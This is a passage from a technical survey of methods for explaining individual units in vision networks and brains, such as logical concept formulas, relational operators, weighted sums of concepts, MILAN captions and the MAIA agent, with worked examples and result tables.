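To check a suspicious concept, they compare two random samples of images. The first contains images in which the formula holds, the concept is present and the unit is active, with the concept's mask highlighted. The second contains images in which the unit is active but the formula, with the concept removed, doesn't hold. Here the unit's activations are highlighted. If the concept is right, the highlighted regions in both samples should show the same sort of thing.

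Unit 1's activations seemed to fall on shops and shop windows, but ADE20K's 150 labels include neither. La Rosa and Gilpin added both concepts to the list and used the model to generate the masks again. The search then included the new concepts in the formula, and the IoU rose.

La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the user corrects the list of concepts, not the explanation. If someone adds a concept that doesn't fit the unit, the search will leave it out. This is a useful safeguard, but it has two gaps. Users who keep adding concepts will eventually find one that raises the score by chance, especially if they test the concept on the same images that gave them the idea. A new concept can also change the masks of the old ones. Each pixel gets only one label from the list, so pixels that become "shop window" are no longer "window" or "door", and the model's less certain decisions elsewhere may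 change too. La Rosa and Gilpin saw only minor effects in their experiments, mostly in the concepts that follow AND NOT, but they advise users to watch for larger ones.

### Can the model draw it?

The open vocabulary lets a user type "curved side of a cylinder", but the phrase is useful only if the model draws a sensible mask for it. La Rosa and Gilpin give reasons to doubt that it will. The models they tested learned from fixed sentence templates such as "a photo of a ...", which suit a dog or a tree much better than a pattern or a surface. When they tried sentences better suited to their purpose, both the masks and the explanations got worse. They think abstract concepts will need models with further training.

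More specific phrases helped. For example, "bird's wing" gave better masks than "wing" when the list was otherwise incomplete. For the cylinder unit, this suggests asking the model for the "side of a can", the "side of a column" and the "side of a bottle" rather than the side of a cylinder. The formula would again be a list of special cases, but the user could then group the three masks under one general name in a small hierarchy of their own, just as Massidda and Bacciu group dogs and cats.

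The masks don't have to be very accurate to improve on whole-object labels. In the invented dataset, each object has 100 pixels, of which 30 lie on the side. Suppose that the model marks 30 pixels of each object as its side and gets 24 of them right. The united label then scores 72 / (90 + 18) = 0.67, compared with a ceiling of 0.30 for whole objects. If the model got only 15 right, the score would be 45 / (90 + 45) = 0.33, barely above that ceiling. Before running the search, it would be sensible to outline the sides by hand in about twenty images and compare them with the model's masks. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the unit doesn't respond to the sides of cylinders or that the model can't find them.

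The list should also cover everything else in the pictures. If it contains only sides of things, the segmentation model has to label the sky as a side of something, which causes errors in every formula that uses that label. La Rosa and Gilpin add "background" and "other" to each of their lists for birds and discard the resulting masks. This works only if the model learned to use such words in training.

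Giving the model every word in a dictionary and letting the search find the right one would take too much memory, because the model computes a score for every concept at every pixel before it picks the best. For 10,000 words and an image of 640 by 480 pixels, that is about 3 billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. Splitting the words into many lists would save memory, but each list would need to be reasonably complete and would require another pass through the dataset. A dictionary also has no entry for most phrases, such as "the side of a cylinder", so a person still has to look at the images and think of the right phrase.

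## Adding operators for position, similarity and degree

New words don't help explain some units. For example, describing the unit for grass around animals requires a *relational operator*, whose result at a position depends on the labels at other positions.

### WITH, CLOSE TO and EXPAND

Harth (2022), in *Understanding individual neurons of ResNet through improved compositional formulas*, added three such operators to Mu and Andreas's search. The search again covered the 512 units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Computing the new operators on full-size masks would have taken too long, so Harth shrank the concept masks to the unit's 7-by-7 grid instead of enlarging the activation map. A grid square counts as "grass" if at least 100 of its 256 pixels carry that label. This avoids the blur that enlarging causes, but small objects, such as a distant cow, may disappear from the masks.

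- *A WITH B* covers the squares of A in every image that also contains B.
- *A CLOSE TO B* covers the squares of A that have B nearby, which means somewhere in the surrounding 5-by-5 block without its corners.
- *EXPAND(A)* covers A and any square that touches at least three squares of A, including diagonally.

Harth introduced EXPAND after noticing that some units fire on a thing and on the squares beside it. The operator applies only to single concepts and doesn't count towards the formula length.

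"Grass CLOSE TO animal" is almost exactly the description we want. WITH also suggests a way to describe unit 25, the one for empty corridors. Harth's three operators don't include WITHOUT, but "A WITHOUT B" could cover the squares of A in images that contain no B. "Corridor WITHOUT person" would then exclude the walls and floor of a crowded corridor. *What is Missing?* (2026) is about neurons that activate when a concept is absent.

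The new operators raised the average IoU, but Harth still calls the accuracy poor. They more clearly changed the kinds of labels in the formulas. The table sorts the 512 units by how many of the three primitives in their formula are scene labels, which cover whole images.

| Operators | No scene labels | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, AND NOT | 52 | 146 | 196 | 118 |
| The same, plus the new operators | 120 | 197 | 136 | 59 |

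Scene labels fell from 58% of all primitives to 42%. Harth had found that even units with three scene labels in their formula usually fire on only a small part of an image, so these labels were probably crude substitutes for something else, such as a relation, as in the invented example of grass in pastures. The search seems to use them less once it can express relations directly. But the choice of score matters even more. When Harth used a variant of IoU that gives less credit to labels covering whole images, only 5 formulas had three scene labels, even without the new operators.

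### What is still missing

Harth suggests that the scores may be low because the formulas need other operators or because the units respond to things that nobody annotated. To look for evidence, Harth asked two people to study two units each. For each unit, they studied its activations for 40 minutes, then drew the regions where they expected it to fire in 60 new images. They beat the algorithm on all four units, by about 27% on average.

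Their descriptions support both explanations, sometimes for the same unit. One person described unit 69 as responding to the front left pocket of a pool table, which a LEFT-OF operator could help express, and to "rectangles on the face of things", which would need labels for shapes. Unit 353 seemed to respond to places where someone could sit within reach of a table. The search didn't choose CLOSE TO for this unit, though the operator looks suited to it. Harth points out that distance in a picture isn't proportional to distance in the scene, so the operator can't determine whether a table is within reach of a chair.

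Four units are too few for firm conclusions. The test also left out the images on which the unit doesn't fire at all, about 95% of the dataset, so it didn't show whether people can predict when a unit won't fire.

### Building NEAR and BOUNDARY from masks

CLOSE TO has a fixed and rather long reach. From the middle of the grid it takes in 21 of the 49 squares, or 43% of the picture. With full-size masks, we can choose the distance. Two standard operations in image processing are enough:

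- widen(B, r) covers every pixel that has some pixel of B within distance r.
- shrink(B, r) covers every pixel for which all pixels within distance r belong to B.

The words "some" and "all" are the quantifiers that pixelwise formulas lack, restricted here to a neighbourhood. We can now define

A NEAR B = A AND widen(B, r)

BOUNDARY(B) = B AND NOT shrink(B, r).

In a small example, two images are each a single row of 20 pixels. The first shows a 4-pixel-wide cow in the middle with grass on both sides, and the second shows only grass. The unit fires on the three grass pixels nearest the cow on each side.

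| Formula | Active pixels covered | Inactive pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 6 | 30 | 0.17 |
| grass WITH cow | 6 | 10 | 0.38 |
| grass NEAR cow, r = 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| grass NEAR cow, r = 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| grass NEAR cow, r = 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |

Even a poorly chosen distance r is much better than "grass" alone. But no single distance suits both a cow that fills the photograph and a cow on the horizon, so it may be better to set r as a fraction of the animal's width.

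A good score for NEAR can also mislead. Suppose a unit detects only animals, but its activation spills over onto their surroundings. If every animal in the dataset stands on grass, the spillover will look like a response to grass. Pictures of dogs on carpets would distinguish the two cases, because a unit that responds to grass should not activate on the carpet.

Some relations depend on the scene rather than on distances in the image. *RelateAnything* (2026) presents a model that predicts relations between objects in an open vocabulary, including spatial terms such as "in front of", "resting on" and "attached to". These labels could distinguish a vase on a table from a vase far behind it. However, the paper's prompt for listing spatial relations limits the list to the 6 to 12 that best define the layout, so the list omits many true relations. If a formula search treated every missing relation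 as false, NOT would become unreliable. The prompt also excludes "between", because that relation needs two reference objects.

BOUNDARY is useful for units such as the one that Hernandez and colleagues found for the top boundaries of horizontal objects. It seems promising for the sides of cylinders too, until we try it. Suppose that the column, the can and the bottle each fill a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and that the curved side is a band across the middle, 10 pixels wide and 3 high. With a boundary one pixel thick, each object gives these counts:

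| Region | Pixels | Active pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| BOUNDARY | 36 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Object without its boundary | 64 | 24 | 0.34 |

The boundary is a thin outline, and the side of a cylinder is a surface that lies mostly inside it. Removing the boundary raises the score above 0.30, the maximum for pixelwise formulas, but only because the band happens to avoid the top and bottom edges. The formula isn't specific to cylinders and would also cover the middle of a door.

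No other operator computed from these masks would solve the problem. Seen from the front, a can and a cereal box may have identical rectangular masks, so any rule that uses only mask shape would give the same result for both. Shading or depth distinguishes them, because each changes differently across a curved surface than across a flat one. Relations could still help if annotators had marked some of the parts. For example, "can BELOW lid" would find roughly the right region of an upright can, but not of one lying on its side.

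### Similar words

Mu and Andreas's NEIGHBORS operator for text stands for an OR over the five words closest in meaning to a given word. It measures closeness using GloVe, a table that gives each word a list of numbers, or *embedding*, based on the words that tend to occur near it in text. Words used in similar contexts get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the operator picks the five words whose embeddings make the smallest angles with the given word's embedding.

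An image search could also use the operator to keep its formulas short. In the invented dataset for the brown unit, "brown AND (dog OR bread)" scores 0.20. Suppose the five words in NEIGHBORS(dog) are "dog", three other animals in the dataset and "leash", and the five in NEIGHBORS(bread) are all the dataset's foods. Then "brown AND (NEIGHBORS(dog) OR NEIGHBORS(bread))" covers 900 active pixels and 50 brown pixels on leashes, so it scores 900 / 1,050 = 0.86.

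A reader who sees NEIGHBORS(dog) will probably think of animals, and won't guess that it includes leashes and leaves out one of the animals. The choice of five neighbours is also arbitrary, since some groups of related concepts have three members and others have fifty. The list of neighbours should therefore appear next to any formula that uses the operator.

Embeddings of this kind also place opposites and contrasting words close together, because they occur in similar sentences. This is a problem for units like 870 in the sentence network. Part of its formula requires "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and Mu and Andreas describe the unit as sensitive to gender. "Woman" is usually among the nearest words to "man", so NEIGHBORS(man) would erase the difference the unit depends on. None of the four formulas in the paper's main figure uses the operator, perhaps for reasons like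 this, and one of them lists "sitting" and "sits" separately.

A text embedding is almost useless for grouping objects with cylindrical sides, such as cans and columns. The nearest words to "can" are likely to be verbs such as "could" and "will", and "column" may end up near words for newspapers. An embedding computed from pictures might group these objects better, but readers would find it just as hard to guess what it had grouped.

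### Describing a unit with a weighted sum

All these formulas answer yes or no, and so they can't say that a unit responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for an image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + ...,

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image and w is the concept's weight.

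They dropped the threshold because of an experiment on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

One of their examples is unit 136, which responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Suppose its description is 4 × snow + 1.5 × dog, where the weights are invented.

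| Picture | P(snow) | P(dog) | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 0.9 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Dog in snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Snow OR dog" would give the same answer for the first three pictures. A method that examined only the strongest activations would probably miss the dogs, as the earlier methods did for this unit. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead represents degree by assigning concepts to ranges of activation, because it finds that each concept produces its own roughly bell-shaped spread of activations within a language model unit. Ranges show how strongly a unit responds to each concept, whereas a sum also predicts what happens when two concepts appear together.

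To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first get P(c|x) for every concept and image, either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images. A regression then chooses weights that predict the unit's average activation over each image, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. From the ten concepts with the largest weights, the method repeatedly adds the one that helps most. It stops at ten concepts, or when adding another would improve the correlation on separate images by 0.02 or less. Explaining each unit takes about four seconds.

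### How well the sums predict

They tested the descriptions on images not used to fit them. A different SigLIP model estimated which concepts were present, and the sum turned these estimates into a predicted activation. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The table compares the results with those of CLIP-Dissect, their earlier method, which was the best of the older methods they tested. CLIP-Dissect gives each unit one concept based on its strongest activations. The last two networks are vision transformers, which don't use convolutional layers in the same way.

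| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, existing labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The weighted sums are clearly better on this test, but the test favours them because the older methods offer only one concept and were not designed to predict weak activations. The comparison also leaves out logical formulas, so it doesn't show that sums describe units better than formulas do. Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums because they are faster to find and don't need a threshold, which are reasonable arguments.

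A correlation of 0.38 means the sum accounts for about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's performance changed. On a scale where a constant prediction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the SigLIP version averaged 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. They believe much of the remaining gap exists because many units have no simple explanation.

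Their method also ignores where things are in the image. A weighted sum can show that a unit responds to cans and columns, but not that it responds to their sides. Oikarinen and Weng suggest computing the concepts for each pixel or small region instead. This would add location, but a weighted sum over whole-object labels still couldn't pick out the sides, because pixels with the same labels would get the same prediction.

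### When brown matters only for animals

In a weighted sum, each concept contributes the same amount whatever else is present. If "brown" adds 0.5 to the prediction for a dog, it also adds 0.5 for a table. But brown affects the brown unit's activation only when the brown thing is an animal or a food.

This example leaves out food to simplify the arithmetic and assumes a dataset with equal numbers of the four kinds of thing below. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error is then 0.5 × brown + 0.5 × animal − 0.25.

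| Thing | Real activation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Brown animal | 1 | 0.75 |
| Brown object | 0 | 0.25 |
| Animal of another colour | 0 | 0.25 |
| Object of another colour | 0 | −0.25 |

The sum wrongly predicts a weak response to brown tables and white horses. Its correlation with the real activations is still 0.82, about twice the averages that Oikarinen and Weng report, so an explanation can make this mistake and still have a very good correlation.

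A threshold would fix this example. Predicting a response whenever 2 × brown + animal + food exceeds 2.5 gives "brown AND (animal OR food)", but it also turns the prediction back into a yes or no. A threshold also doesn't work for every combination. For example, no weights and threshold over "brown" and "animal" can describe a unit that fires only on brown animals and on things that are neither brown nor animals.

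A more general solution is an *interaction term*, a product such as brown × animal, which is 1 only when both are present. With a weight of 1, this term alone fits the table perfectly. The two concepts have to apply to the same pixels, because a product computed for the whole image would wrongly predict a response to a photograph of a white horse in front of a brown barn. We could also give weights to formulas, for instance 3 × (brown AND animal) + 1 × (brown AND food), which would keep both the logic and the degree.

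### The price of a richer language

Interaction terms are numerous. Oikarinen and Weng's concept list includes 6,800 English nouns, which alone form 23 million pairs. Relational operators have a similar cost. La Rosa and Gilpin give the number of formulas with exactly k primitives as

mᵏ⁻¹ × V × (V − 1) × ... × (V − k + 1),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and m is the number of operators that can join a new primitive to the formula. WITH, CLOSE TO and a symmetric version called CLOSE, which Harth also defines, raise m from three to six. EXPAND gives each concept a second version and so doubles V. Together they multiply Mu and Andreas's 12 billion formulas of length three by 32, to about 390 billion. At length ten, they multiply the number of formulas by more than 500,000.

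Beam search still works fairly well with these operators, since each round has only four times as many formulas to score. The guarantee of La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search, however, holds only if no operator covers a pixel that both of its inputs leave out, and widening a mask adds such pixels. One workaround is to widen every concept in advance and add the results to the vocabulary as ordinary primitives. "Grass NEAR animal" then becomes "grass AND widened animal", which the algorithm can handle. But widened masks overlap the things around them, so fewer pixels carry just one label, which slows the algorithm.

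Overfitting is a more serious problem than computing time. Adding an operator can never lower the best possible score, because every old formula is still available, so an improvement alone proves little. A new operator can raise the score for an irrelevant reason, as in the formula that removes the boundary of a can. Trying several distances for NEAR and keeping the best makes a chance improvement more likely.

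Checking whether the new formula sounds sensible isn't a reliable safeguard. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) took pairs of units from sparse autoencoders and examined the words and word fragments on which both fire. For 31% of the pairs, a rule described this shared set well. The paper also used a language model to judge whether the shared set captured what the two units had in common. The answer was yes for 38% of the sets that a rule described well on new data and for 37% of the others, so the judgement barely helped to tell them apart.

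A better safeguard is to choose the operators and distances on one set of images and score the formula on another. Oikarinen and Weng's stopping rule would also suit logical formulas. The search would accept a new primitive or operator only if it improved the score by a set amount on images that the search hadn't used.

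## Describing a unit in ordinary language

"Sides of cylinders" and "brown animals and foods" are good descriptions, but neither is a formula. A computer could generate such phrases in English from a unit's images, instead of us extending a formal language until it can express them. Hernandez and colleagues built a method called MILAN (for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons") that does this. It produced the description "grass around animals" used earlier.

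### How MILAN works

MILAN represents a unit by its *exemplar set*, the 15 images that activate it most strongly. A mask on each image marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. MILAN does not use the rest of the dataset to describe the unit.

To learn how people describe such sets, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of 20,272 units from seven networks. Four of the networks classify images, two generate them, and one learned from unlabelled pictures. Three crowd workers described each unit in a sentence, after reading that the highlighted regions might show one thing or several. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it, for a total of roughly $4,900.

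Two models learn from this dataset. The first is a *captioner*, which estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees exemplar set E would write description d. An existing image classifier turns each of the 15 images into a list of features, taken from its early and late layers and weighted towards the highlighted regions. The captioner then writes a description one word at a time, giving some images more weight than others for each word. The second is a small language model that receives no images and estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit.

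For a new unit, the captioner proposes 50 candidates, and MILAN returns the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

The first term rewards a description that suits the images, and the second rewards one that people seldom write.

### "Text" or "text on screens"?

A unit in AlexNet's third layer responds to text on screens, but the human description of it was just "text". That is accurate but doesn't distinguish this unit from others that respond to writing. The following table shows how the second term helps. The probabilities are invented, and the last three columns give the score when the weight on log p(d) is 0, 0.2 or 1.

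| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Weight 0 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.20 | 0.02 | −1.61 | −0.83 | 2.30 |
| text on screens | 0.15 | 0.0005 | −1.90 | −0.38 | 5.70 |
| screens text glowing | 0.002 | 0.000001 | −6.21 | −3.45 | 7.60 |

With a weight of 0, the method picks the most probable description, "text". A weight of 1 gives the *pointwise mutual information* in the method's name, which favours the garbled third candidate because it is so rare. Hernandez and colleagues found that a weight of 1 tended to produce clumsy English, since it penalises common words such as "the". With a weight of 0.2, a description 40 times rarer than another gets an advantage of 40^0.2, or about 2.1, so the method picks "text on screens" if the captioner gives it at least about half the probability of "text".

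Rarity is only a rough substitute for specificity. MILAN doesn't check whether the unit stays inactive on text on paper, because the exemplar set contains only images that activate the unit. If the dataset had many screens and few books, a unit that responds to any text might get the same description.

The brown unit would have the same problem. Fifteen pictures of bears, deer and bread fit "brown animals and foods", but they also fit "animals and foods" and "brown things". Pictures such as a white horse or a brown shoe would distinguish these descriptions, but they don't activate the unit, so they can't be in the set. Fifteen images may also miss part of what the unit does. If food appears in 5% of the images that strongly activate it, a random 15 of them will contain no food 46% of the time (0.95^15).

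### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all but one of their networks and compared its descriptions of the remaining network with the human ones. They used *BERTScore*, which pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. It measures similarity with embeddings from a language model, so "puppy" counts as a partial match for "dog". A score of 1 means the texts are identical. The last column shows how well the human descriptions agreed with one another.

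| Held-out network | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet (Places365) | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 (Places365) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

"Captioner alone" means choosing the most probable description. Including the second term, as in the next column, adds between 0.01 and 0.08. MILAN also works to some extent on kinds of network it was not trained on. It scored 0.34 on a vision transformer after training only on convolutional networks, and 0.27 on classifiers after training only on image generators.

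The formulas score much lower than single words, although a formula can express everything a single word from the same vocabulary can. Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons. The formulas had a smaller vocabulary, because their masks came from one annotated dataset, while Network Dissection used masks from several segmentation models. The formulas also contained up to three primitives, and the extra words lowered their precision.

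A simplified score that counts only exact word matches shows the effect of the extra words. Suppose a person describes a unit as "water", and explanations are scored by F1, the usual way of combining precision and recall. The label "water" scores 1. The formula "water OR river AND NOT blue" scores 0.29, because only one of its six words matches, giving a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1. The formula scores lower because it describes the unit in more detail than the person did and because it includes capitalised operators such as OR, which people rarely write.

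BERTScore compares a description only with other descriptions, not with the unit's activations. This favours MILAN, because it learned its phrasing from crowd workers who were given the same instructions as the people who wrote the reference descriptions. A test based on activations ranks the methods differently. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between SigLIP's predictions and real activations, as in the earlier test of weighted sums. On a ResNet-50, logical formulas averaged 0.140, Network Dissection 0.124 and MILAN 0.092. All three correlations are low, but they suggest that much of the formulas' disadvantage in the table comes from their wording.

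MILAN's scores are also higher than the agreement between people, but the two can't be compared directly. Each unit has three human descriptions, and BERTScore commonly keeps the best match when there are several references, which would raise MILAN's score. A short, typical phrase can also be closer to three people's descriptions than they are to one another. If people write "zebras", "striped shirts" and "black and white lines", the word "stripes" agrees fairly well with all three. MILAN writes shorter descriptions than people do, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5. It used only 1,002 different words in more than 51,000 descriptions, compared with 4,597 in the human dataset.

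MILAN's vocabulary has fewer words than the 1,105 concepts in Mu and Andreas's image search. Its greater range must come mostly from the kinds of words it has, including prepositions such as "around", and from being able to combine them as English does.

### Searching and sorting units by their descriptions

Written descriptions let someone find units in a network by searching for a word. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, half of which had the name of the correct class printed in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with a random, usually wrong, class name in the corner. MILAN had described 1,024 of the network's units, and 300 of the descriptions mentioned text, words or letters. Switching off 13 of those 300 units, chosen by a measure of importance, raised the accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Using the same measure to choose from all the units,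 regardless of their descriptions, raised it by less than 1 point.

The number 13 was chosen using the test results, which someone repairing a real network couldn't use. Using ordinary validation images to decide when to stop would have given a gain of 3.1 points. Even so, the descriptions were accurate enough to find units that caused errors.

They also sorted units by the grammar of their descriptions. Switching off the units with the most adjectives or prepositions reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy more than switching off random ones. Switching off units whose descriptions combine very different words, such as "animals, vehicles, and vases", reduced accuracy less than switching off random ones. The unit with that description also made the network easy to fool. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the picture as "amphibian", another class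 that this unit supports.

Some of these differences may reflect where the units are in the network. Descriptions with adjectives are most common in early layers, and those with very different words in late layers. An early layer of a ResNet-18 has far fewer units than a late layer, and all later layers depend on them, so losing one may do more damage whatever it detects. Comparing units within the same layer would remove this problem.

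### MILAN's mistakes

Some of MILAN's descriptions are wrong, such as when it described one unit's brass instruments as noodle dishes. Others are vague, such as "similar color patterns". Vague descriptions are harder to catch because nothing in the images contradicts them.

MILAN also sometimes describes what surrounds the highlighted regions. This is a particular risk for the cylinder unit, because the side of a can is surrounded by the rest of the can. Some of the captioner's features come from later layers, where receptive fields are large, so the side of a can and the whole can are likely to have similar features. MILAN might then describe the unit as "cans and bottles", which is no better than the formula.

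The captioner would also have to have learned to use the word "sides" in this way. People do describe units with phrases like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which MILAN also produced for a network it hadn't seen. A captioner that can choose its words freely is able to give the right description, but that freedom doesn't make it likely to do so.

### Formulas against sentences

Mu and Andreas argued for formulas before MILAN existed, because a formula refers directly to features of the data and its IoU explicitly measures its quality. Natural language explanations come from models that are themselves hard to interpret and prone to error, and Mu and Andreas note that simple methods of this kind often mention evidence that isn't in the input. Hernandez and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that MILAN relies on another black-box model, and describe it as a complement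 to formal verification and expert review.

Anyone who has the masks can score "column OR can OR bottle" on the cylinder unit and will get 0.30, which means that the formula describes the unit badly. "Sides of cylinders" describes the unit well, but nobody can compute its score until someone decides what counts as a cylinder. Suppose that a similar unit fires on 90 pixels of straight-sided cans and 30 pixels of slightly tapered drinking glasses. A judge who counts the glasses as cylinders would give the description an IoU of 120 / 120 = 1, and a stricter judge would give it 90 / 120 = 0.75.

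Formulas need such decisions too, but the annotators made them in advance. For example, they decided whether a biscuit tin is a "can", and every later user of the dataset uses that decision. This makes results repeatable, but a formula can only be applied to images that someone, or a segmentation model, has labelled, while a person can apply a sentence to any new picture. The next section looks at restricted languages that might keep more of both advantages.

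### Descriptions from language models

General-purpose language models have since replaced the captioner. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used one language model to explain the units of another. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes their procedure, which it applies to a new kind of network. A language model writes an explanation of a unit's behaviour, then uses that explanation to simulate the unit's activations on new inputs. The explanation's score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

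This partly answers Mu and Andreas's objection, because a sentence describing a unit now has a score. However, the score depends on the model that does the simulating, so a good description gets a low score if the model misinterprets it.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the simplest version of this approach. It gives a model up to five samples that activate a unit most strongly and asks it to complete the phrase "this neuron activates for ..." in one short sentence, without hedging. A second prompt tests whether the description separates other activating samples from random ones. In early results, adding heatmaps of the network's attention raised the F1 score by about 0.2.

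Because hedging is banned, a unit with no clear pattern still gets a confident description, much as Network Dissection always returns the best-matching entry on its list. Comparison with random samples is also an easy test, because "animals" would separate brown animals from random pictures nearly as well as the right description.

### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, applied the approach to biological neurons. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first area of a macaque's visual cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They couldn't show a monkey a million pictures, so they used a *digital twin*, a network trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. Their procedure has four steps:

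1. The digital twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, which gives the 15 that activate it most and the 15 that activate it least.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, writes a detailed caption for each of these photographs.
3. The same model reads the captions and writes a short description of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it.
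4. An image generator makes new pictures from each description, and the digital twin predicts the neuron's response to them.

Pictures made from the activating descriptions drove about 96% of the neurons in both V1 and V4 above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random photographs did so for only about 10%. Pictures made from the suppressing descriptions pushed 97.6% of the V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56% of the V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that V1 neurons may respond to features too fine to describe in words.

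These results come from predicted responses. Lad and colleagues also shifted, resized and rotated each picture to suit the neuron before measuring the response, so the descriptions didn't have to specify position, size or angle. Nor does a strong response show that a description is narrow enough. If a neuron responded only to brown animals, pictures made from the description "animals" would include plenty of brown ones and might still produce a strong response.

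The third step works from captions alone, so a feature missing from the captions can't appear in the description. Lad and colleagues asked for captions detailed enough to redraw the picture, including its textures, lighting and spatial relations. For the cylinder unit, even a detailed caption might mention a can, its colour and its label but not the shape of its side.

### MAIA, an agent that runs experiments

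All these methods write a description from images chosen in advance. MAIA (for "Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent"), a system from 2024, can also run new experiments before it settles on an answer. It consists of a vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, that writes short Python programs using a set of tools. The tools let it

- find the 15 ImageNet images that activate a unit most strongly,
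- generate a picture from a text prompt and measure the unit's response,
- edit a picture, for example by replacing a dog with a lion, and measure the response again,
- ask a fresh copy of the model, which knows nothing of the earlier results, to describe a picture,
- keep a log of its experiments.

An agent like this could produce the pictures that an exemplar set lacks. For the brown unit, it could turn a brown dog white and then replace the dog with a brown shoe. If the response disappeared both times, neither "animals" nor "brown things" would fully describe the unit. For the cylinder unit, it could compare a can with a box of the same size and colour.

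MAIA's developers removed some of its tools to see which mattered. The agent did worse without the strongly activating images, and also without generated ones. A better image generator improved the results, so the tools may have limited MAIA more than its reasoning did. The generator sometimes failed to draw what the prompt asked for, and the editor followed instructions to replace something more reliably than instructions to remove it. The developers also found that MAIA needed human supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few examples.

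### Units with known answers

A description of a real unit is hard to grade because nobody knows the correct answer. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an earlier benchmark, FIND, that avoids this problem by using synthetic units whose behaviour is known. One imitates a language-model unit that responds to ground transportation. An agent can see only the unit's outputs, so it has to try words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car" and work out the pattern.

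MAIA's developers built 85 synthetic units for images. Each one uses a segmentation model to find a concept that the developers specified in words. There are three kinds:

- units for a single concept, such as stripes,
- units for either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments,
- units for one concept in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash.

The third kind resembles the unit for grass around animals. Human judges saw two descriptions at a time and chose the one closer to the true description. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to a human expert's in 53%. However, the experts' descriptions beat MILAN's in 83% of comparisons, more often than MAIA's did, so the 53% figure doesn't show that MAIA is as good as an expert.

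The synthetic units also leave out the hardest cases. The developers used only concepts that the segmentation model could already find, so the test could include a unit for the sides of cylinders only if a model could draw those sides. It remains uncertain whether open-vocabulary methods can do this.

### Are the newer descriptions better?

On real units, MAIA's descriptions also predicted activations better than MILAN's did. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that MAIA and another method based on language models, *Describe-and-Dissect*, did no better overall than simpler methods. They tested the methods on 100 random units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. Crowd workers marked the images that fitted each description, and each description's score was the correlation between these marks and the unit's activations. To keep the comparison fair, each weighted sum was limited to one concept.

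| Method | How it describes a unit | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one concept | Concept that best predicts all activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| *Describe-and-Dissect* | Language model, from the strongest activations | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Concept from a list | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | ImageNet class or broader group | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | Agent that runs experiments | 0.122 | 0.094 |

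Oikarinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results of the language-model methods. These methods concentrate on the strongest activations, so their descriptions are too specific to cover the weaker ones. The descriptions also vary more in quality, and a few very poor ones lower the average.

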